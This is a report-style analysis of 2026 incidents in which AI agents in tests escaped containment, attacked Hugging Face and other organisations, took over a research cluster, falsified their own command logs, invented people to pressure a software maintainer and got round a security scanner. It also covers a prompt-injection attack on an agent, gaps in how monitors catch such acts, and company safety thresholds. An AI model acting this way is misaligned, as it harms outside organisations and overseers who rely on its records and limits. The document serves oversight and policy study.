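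A company whose agent stops less often to ask permission has an advantage with busy customers, and current products reflect this. By default, a classifier rather than the developer now reviews most of Claude Code's actions in the terminal, and an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions" turns permission requests off. OpenAI also uses models to review agents' actions in its products, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

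An automatic reviewer may well be safer than a tired developer, because it checks the four-hundredth request as carefully as the first. But if it misses a certain kind of harmful request, every customer's agent can get that kind of request approved.

### Mistakes, hidden instructions and workarounds

Some of the harm agents cause is accidental. An agent told to delete old test records might find the keys to two databases in one file, use the wrong key and delete customers' records. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but people will also trust them with bigger jobs.

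Attackers can also cause harm through text that the agent reads. The developer's instructions and the contents of a web page reach the model in one long prompt, so an attacker can hide text in the page that the model treats as an instruction. In January 2026 the security company Prompt Armor showed that such an attack could make Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, hand over a user's files. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the attack worked even though Cowork by default limited which sites it could contact.

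An agent can also work around a restriction to finish its task. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it saw this during limited internal use of a model trained for long jobs. In one case, the model got past a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, and it told the user it was doing so. OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and later restored limited access.

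### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known incident began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI ran on several models in July 2026. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, though they could install software packages from an internal OpenAI server.

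Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not give the agent a way in. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these left a request for help on the package server, where other agents found it. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the server as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the group. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

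Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out that OpenAI had first said the agents wanted the test answers. But within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting their flags, without attacking anyone.

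The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own commands, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though the ones Wijk and colleagues noticed were all small tests.

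The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for other company systems. They also got into accounts on four other online services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026). In September, Deutscher's *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (2026) reported another case.

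OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An agent first left a message on the package server on 12 May, during training, and one team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. When heavy use by agents made the server fail in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board. Staff rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

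OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI set the dates the outside investigation covered, the two sides agreed to limit it to seven questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. Their counts are therefore estimates. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation", half in jest. The investigators' report also doesn't explain how training produced this behaviour.

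### OpenAI's own research computers

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but they continued to attack OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two events on 19 July. In one, agents broke out of their isolated environment and took control of the machine it ran on. In the other, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to gain administrator access to a cluster of research computers, then changed network settings in a way that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or customers' data.

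A security alert flagged unusual activity the same day. OpenAI stopped the tests, and early on 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They then began rebuilding the whole cluster. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every model in the family behind the Hugging Face attack, but six days later it found another version still running.

The agents that took over the cluster were different from the ones that had attacked Hugging Face, so shutting down one badly behaved model would not have been enough. Anything a model leaves on a shared system can help a later model.

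OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training agents to stop and report a broken task instead of looking for a way around it. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

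### The AI Security Institute's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents attacked simulated networks. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

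Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. These figures therefore do not mean that Mythos 5 would misbehave in a fifth of such tests.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

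The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert on the 28th, but the alert came from general network monitoring because the institute had no monitoring of the tests themselves. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made it look impossible to complete the task without breaking the rules. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, since agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute now restricts internet access, is introducing live monitoring, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

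### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which it discusses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The count later rose to four after a search of 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

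Anthropic found these cases by looking back, because it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the tests ran. It has since added a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the action runs, end the task and alert a person. It also asks outside testers to confirm that a test is properly sealed and its tasks are solvable. In October the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

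### Rogue agents or poor containment?

The published records mostly show agents trying to complete a test or get a good score. A headline in Scientific American said that *AI agents went rogue again*, but "rogue" suggests that the agents turned against their developers to pursue their own aims. Willison holds the testers responsible and describes the British case as the institute accidentally attacking others with the safety filters off. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but OpenAI delayed its own research to deal with the consequences.

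Poor containment explains how the agents reached real systems, most clearly in Anthropic's case, where the tests gave Claude false information about its surroundings and one fictional target had the same name as a real website. Conditions also affected how OpenAI's models behaved. In a test built after the attack, the models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness.

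But the containment failures do not explain why the agents used the opening as they did. At OpenAI, some agents attacked Hugging Face even though they had written that it was an unrelated company, while others with the same access declined. Anthropic accepts that both its security and its models were at fault. It says that Claude may have explained away signs that the internet was real, and that Claude was willing to do harm to solve the task.

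An Anthropic experiment supports the view that training matters. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked other companies' simulated systems. Several of Anthropic's public models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations.

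The disagreement affects what companies should do next. If containment were the whole problem, better isolation would solve it. Mowshowitz, writing about OpenAI's long-running model, argues that monitoring won't keep working on models that look for ways around their restrictions, because they will get better at finding them. OpenAI's review suggests that monitoring would have worked against the agents of July 2026, but it can't show that the same monitors would catch a more capable model, especially one that had learned to falsify its records on a larger scale.

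### What a low rate of flagged actions shows

AI companies now use AI to watch their own agents. One OpenAI system reviewed tens of millions of interactions with internal agents, according to AI News. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's outputs and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002 percent.

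Such figures are good evidence that agents spend nearly all their time on ordinary work, but they are less reassuring about rare disasters. At those rates, 20 million outputs could include almost 2,000 attempts to get around a restriction and almost 40 unauthorised transfers. Each transfer counts equally in the percentage, whether it contains a harmless log file or the password to a research cluster.

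A low reported rate also leaves out violations the monitor missed. A monitor that flags 1,000 violations has missed about 110 if it catches nine in ten, or 9,000 if it catches one in ten, and the reported rate is the same either way. A company can estimate the share its monitor catches by having people or agents break the rules on purpose and counting how many of those violations it flags. In October 2026, testers from METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since widened that monitoring.

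The share of actions that a safeguard blocks is just as ambiguous, because a low share may mean that the agents behave well or that the safeguard is lenient. The share also covers only actions where the safeguard runs. In July, OpenAI's monitors were running on most of its internal coding agents but not on the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### What the incidents say about competition

The security tests are weak evidence about how commercial coding agents behave. Testers asked models to hack, removed safeguards that customers' agents have, and sometimes set tasks that no agent could complete honestly. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for sale.

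However, OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents. A customer who leaves an agent alone with a week-long programming job wants both qualities. OpenAI thinks its training for teamwork between agents led to the unauthorised messages, so a feature that helps sell coding agents may have contributed to the attack. The model that got around the security scanner was in ordinary internal use and had not been told to hack. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

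There is also some evidence that companies moved too fast. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. Anthropic doesn't say that competition caused the rush, though a company less worried about its rivals would have had less reason to hurry.

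Competition has not prevented every precaution that slows product development. In a security effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. It did this months before the July attacks became public, while Claude Code and Codex were competing for customers.

Customers can see when a coding agent deletes their files, but they can't see how a company isolates an unreleased model during a test. In July, the agents in OpenAI's products had protections that its test agents lacked. Companies could make the risk from ordinary coding work easier to judge by publishing how often their agents exceed instructions under each permission setting and how many planted violations their monitors catch.

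## Do the companies' AI research thresholds restrain them?

On 10 November 2026, shortly before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the AI research threshold in its own safety policy. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or a fuller account of the risks. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based that conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build, not on any model it already had. The policy did not require the company to slow down, although until February 2026 it had committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

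### What the thresholds are

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold that the company can cross in two ways. The first is if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", where Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

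The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

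The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two AI research thresholds. The company crosses one when its use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It crosses the other when AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

| Threshold | What it calls for | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests, better searches for weaknesses, outside review | Risk reports cover internal models that add significant risk |
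| OpenAI, High | Strong security against theft of the model | Covered mainly through security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Covered during development |
| Google DeepMind, both | Stronger security and a review of the case that the model is safe | Covered if the internal use is large-scale |

Meta's framework of February 2025 and xAI's of August 2025 did not set a threshold for automated AI research.

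OpenAI's Critical level has the clearest requirement to halt, but a company could make a lot of progress before reaching it. If its models improved at five times the 2024 pace for four months, it would make as much progress as in 20 months at the old pace while the evidence built up. OpenAI could stop sooner if it recognised that a model was a superhuman research scientist, but that would take the kind of judgement that measuring the pace is supposed to replace.

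OpenAI judged GPT-5.3-Codex, its February 2026 coding model, below High on self-improvement but treated it as High in cybersecurity. Its newer agents are harder to classify. They still fail most day-long tasks without human help, but a researcher can run many at once, and the threshold depends on their combined effect. Because the framework compares AI with a kind of employee it doesn't much resemble, OpenAI has to decide how many unreliable agents would have the same effect as one reliable assistant.

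### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic added an AI research threshold to its policy in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, kept only a threshold for acceleration. A model would cross it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

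Models were getting close to the entry-level test when Anthropic dropped it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that by August a substantial number of the company's engineers were starting to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. One argument for dropping the test is that a model could do a junior researcher's job without speeding up progress much, if senior researchers or computing power were the bottleneck. But the old policy would have required safeguards earlier than the new one does.

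Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) introduced the current pair of tests in April. It compared the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, added that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress the company made before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models.

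Suppose a company's models once gained 15 points a year on an index, but good ideas have become so scarce that the models would now gain only 10 without AI. With AI, they gain 20. Under the April wording, AI has doubled the pace and the company may well have crossed the threshold. Under the July wording, the models would have to gain 30 points a year to cross it.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that AI might only be making up for a slowdown in everything else, so progress could continue at a steady pace, and the company wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That makes sense, but the timing is awkward because the new wording took effect one week before the date on which Anthropic assessed its models for its next risk report. In April, the threshold required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, and in July Anthropic changed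 this to "seems likely to". Both edits made the threshold harder to cross.

The versions in between changed less. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

### The end of the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 also ended Anthropic's promise that, whatever other companies did, it would hold back models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if other companies do not. It argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would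 lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet.

The strength of the argument depends on the size of the lead. If a company stops for three months when a rival is one month behind, the rival reaches the same capability a month later than the company would have, and may be less careful. A company with a one-year lead could stop for three months and still be nine months ahead.

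Anthropic's policy has a clause for the second case. It applies if the company has developed, or will soon develop, a model past the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Under another clause, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It also promises a significant effort to match any single safeguard that a rival does much better at a similar cost, but doesn't promise to delay for it.

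These clauses don't cover the companies' actual situation, a close race in which nobody can be sure that every rival is careful. OpenAI's best models are about level with Anthropic's, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon cross the threshold. It would also struggle to get strong evidence about every rival's safeguards, which are mostly private, and the second commitment doesn't apply if even one rival's are in doubt. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that leaves the decision to the people under the most competitive pressure.

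OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their commitments partly conditional on what other developers do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it has to say so publicly and keep its own protections stronger than that developer's. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

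Mowshowitz objects that this defeats the purpose of such policies, which was to commit companies in advance to specific actions if specific things happened. He now expects a company whose model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless to rewrite the threshold or find another way around it. He accepts that a company should sometimes loosen its rules, but wants the bar to be much higher, especially when a model is about to test them. He also expects companies to hold back an obviously dangerous model even if it technically crosses no threshold, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far.

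If he is right in both directions, the companies' restraint comes from their own judgement, and the thresholds mainly require them to explain it. That requirement still has some value, because Anthropic publishes every version of its threshold with a list of changes, and outsiders therefore know that it became harder to cross.

### How a company decides whether progress has doubled

Anthropic's policy illustrates a doubling with "effective scale-up", the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale-up is 9 times. Two such years give 81 times, so progress has doubled when a single year brings about 81. The new pace, as a multiple of the old one, is

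log(scale-up this year) / log(scale-up in a normal year)

Suppose a company triples its computing power again and estimates that its algorithms became 20 times as efficient. The combined scale-up is 60 times, so the new pace is log 60 / log 9, or 1.86 times the old one, just short of a doubling. But algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure, and other reasonable methods might give a gain of 15 or 35 times. The company also has to decide which past years were normal. The table gives the new pace for each combination.

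| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Normal year is 7 times | Normal year is 9 times | Normal year is 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 times | 1.96 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| 20 times | 2.10 | 1.86 | 1.65 |
| 35 times | 2.39 | 2.12 | 1.87 |

Three of the nine results are above 2. The company could defend either answer without misreporting any data.

It then has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would have reached 1.2 times the old pace, so AI has made progress only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A strict reading of the policy could require the pace to reach 2.4 times the old one, twice what it would have been without AI. Cotra instead compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped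 much. On that reading, METR's findings suggested to her that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The company can also treat the threshold as crossed based on a forecast, because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress. This is sensible for a warning, which is most useful early. It also lets the company choose, within limits, when to announce a crossing, by being more or less confident about its next models.

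### What the August 2026 risk report decided

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the company's models as of 15 July, including Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that Model 2 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company was "less confident in this assessment".

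To test whether a model could replace its research staff, Anthropic used CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the level for a model that could replace its research staff at 85 percent.

The score is hard to interpret. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so Model 2 could probably diagnose well over 62.8 percent of the full set. If Anthropic had removed half of the problems and Model 2 could solve all of those, it would score 81 percent on the full set. But finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job, and a model could reach 85 percent without being able to work out what its team should study next year.

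The acceleration test depended on the private estimate of just below two. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". As the table above shows, ordinary choices about measurement can change the estimate by much more than the gap between it and two.

In a review published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic designed the threshold as a "potential early warning". The company most fears a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, producing an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within one year.

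If a normal year brings a scale-up of 9 times, the lower end of that range, a thousandfold scale-up in a year, is only about 3.1 times the normal pace. A company that had already doubled its pace would need a further increase only slightly larger than the first to reach it. The 9 is Anthropic's illustration, not a measurement, but any similar figure gives a similar result. An early warning at double the pace may therefore leave less time than one might expect from a thousandfold figure.

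METR had been more critical of the previous report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. In May it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and had overlooked that research might speed up substantially before AI could automate all of it. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of information that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review appears to have improved the reasoning, but the model had already been in use for months.

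### Models that stay inside the company

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 and was not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model from customers makes it harder to misuse, but does little about the risks that AI research thresholds are meant to address. Those risks come from using the model inside the company, where it can speed up research and sabotage its successors.

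Anthropic reviews the risks before it uses a new model widely on its own work. It first limited Model 2 to parts of the company with better controls. But according to Mowshowitz, this review is much shorter than the one before a public release and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. He would prefer the main review to come before wide internal use, which may now be the most dangerous step.

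The public learns about internal models later. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, the public's most recent report could therefore describe models from seven months ago. If the pace of progress had doubled, those seven months would bring as much progress as 14 months used to. The policy reduces this delay by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic itself determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public.

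### What happened when Anthropic crossed the threshold

Anthropic's public position on whether it had met the threshold changed quickly during the autumn. In September, Anthropic estimated in its safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had sped up progress by at least 1.5 times, Mowshowitz notes. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment followed on 5 November. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

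This counts against the strongest form of Mowshowitz's criticism. Anthropic announced that the threshold had been crossed when it could have waited for a model that clearly crossed it. But METR had just published evidence for the same conclusion, a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons not to play down its risks, and the announcement did not commit Anthropic to any delay.

The threshold calls for a list of safeguards, and Anthropic has finished at least one, an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with the outside researchers it pays to find jailbreaks. The goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it does little to show whether agents can be trusted to do research.

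The plan to log all critical development work and have AI search it for signs of trouble is more relevant, but coverage was still partial in the August report. One monitor checked the output of the most common kinds of internal agent. A newer monitor, which also covered prompts, checked only a quarter of the steps in which the most common coding agents might do something consequential. Staff then reviewed about 50 flagged cases a week by hand. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was not close to having all the planned safeguards, and that even the full list would not be enough.

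The policy doesn't require any of this before training. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

Crossing the threshold should also bring stricter outside review. The policy requires this review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. The difference between the two November statements matters here because if the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no current model has, Anthropic could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. It could commission the review anyway, as it did with METR in the summer.

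### Does competition weaken these rules?

Anthropic says it dropped its unconditional commitment because it did not want to stop while rivals continued. Mowshowitz interprets its listing documents to mean that it will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the industry does. Without an agreement to slow down together, each company can cite the others as its reason for continuing.

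It is harder to show that competition caused the later rewording. The July changes have a reasonable explanation, and Anthropic admits the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. A company with no rivals might have had to fix the same wording, but it would have had less reason to do so in a way that delays crossing the threshold. An outsider can't tell which motive was stronger.

The companies' actions in 2026 may be better evidence than their written policies. Despite competition, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and Anthropic froze most new product features, but neither was responding to an AI research threshold. A doubling in the pace of research is a different kind of trigger, because nothing has visibly gone wrong and the company benefits from it.

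Whether the thresholds restrain a company also depends on who judges its risk assessments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether an assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make Anthropic's own risks less important. The Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

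### Outside reviewers and the law

METR has come closest to that role. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from misaligned agents inside AI companies. The later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was more limited. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

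The policy sets a higher standard for the reviews it requires. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish what they like, including criticism of how the company treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. A voluntary review can be just as candid, but the company decides whether it happens and on what terms.

California has gone further than most governments in regulating companies' internal use of their own AI models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and regularly send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state. The law doesn't limit how much research a company may automate or require it to get approval first.

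SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer, which would put them outside the definition. The company can be a frontier developer because of one large model, while the definition excludes some of its most useful research models. As algorithms improve, the definition will miss more models that are as capable as those it once covered.

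The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But the resulting duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. The Act's introductory text suggests that these duties need not cover a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model used to build the company's next product is essential to that product. Until someone tests that argument, a company can reduce its European duties by using its best research model only internally.

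The US federal commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under an accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are choosing auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. An auditor with access to internal models could examine claims about the pace of research, but only if the standards require it.

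*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 proposal by Clymer and colleagues, suggests what such standards might contain. It recommends that developers whose agents do much of their research continue to understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models. It says these developers should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. It also recommends that they promptly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research, and protect their most important software from theft by people or AI systems.

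An auditor could check much of this without deciding whether progress had doubled. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents took control of a cluster of research computers, and its staff needed several days to find and shut down every related model. That is a weakness in the second safeguard at any pace of research, and rewording a threshold would not fix it.

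## Can competing companies slow down together?

A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors but reduces the danger only a little, because its rivals carry on. By the summer of 2026, leaders of American AI companies were coming to agree that progress might soon have to slow but that no company could risk going first, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They have since proposed several ways to slow down together, including a common limit on how well new models may predict text.

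### Why one company gains little by slowing alone

Suppose two equally good companies compete for a market worth 100 points. If both race or both slow down, each gets 50. If only one slows down, it gets 20 and its rival gets 80. The chance of a disaster is 20 percent if both race, 15 percent if one races and 5 percent if neither does. If each company would lose 100 points in a disaster, a company that races while its rival slows down can expect 80 − 0.15 × 100, or 65 points. The table gives the other results, as well as the results if each company would lose 400 points.

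| This company | Its rival | Result if a disaster costs 100 | Result if a disaster costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 45 | 30 |
| Races | Slows | 65 | 20 |
| Slows | Races | 5 | −40 |
| Races | Races | 30 | −30 |

When a disaster costs 100, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 30 each, although they would get 45 each if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

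When a disaster costs 400, a company does best by copying its rival. Neither company wants to break an agreement to slow down, but each will race if it suspects the other is racing. A company does better by slowing down alone only when a disaster costs more than 600.

Companies that greatly fear a disaster therefore mainly need a way to check on each other. Companies that fear it less also need a penalty for cheating. Suppose a government catches a company racing 60 percent of the time and fines it 50 points when it does. The average fine is 30 points, so racing against a rival that slows down now brings 35 points, less than the 45 from slowing down. If inspectors catch racing only 30 percent of the time, it brings 50 points, more than slowing down. Inspectors also need a shared measure of progress to define what counts as a violation.

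Another reason for governments to be involved is that most of the harm from a disaster would probably fall on people outside the companies. A company may therefore do best by racing even when everyone else would be much better off if it slowed down.

### From the July statement to proposals for law

In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded leading companies in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, as Fortune reported. OpenAI then called for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

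On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its main request, quoted by Willison, is that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The statement asks for the ability to slow down later, so rivals could sign it without giving anything up. It does not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that preparing to slow down is still necessary because companies and governments will be too late if they wait until they need to coordinate.

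Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet. In his view, slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks today's models are strong enough for that, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

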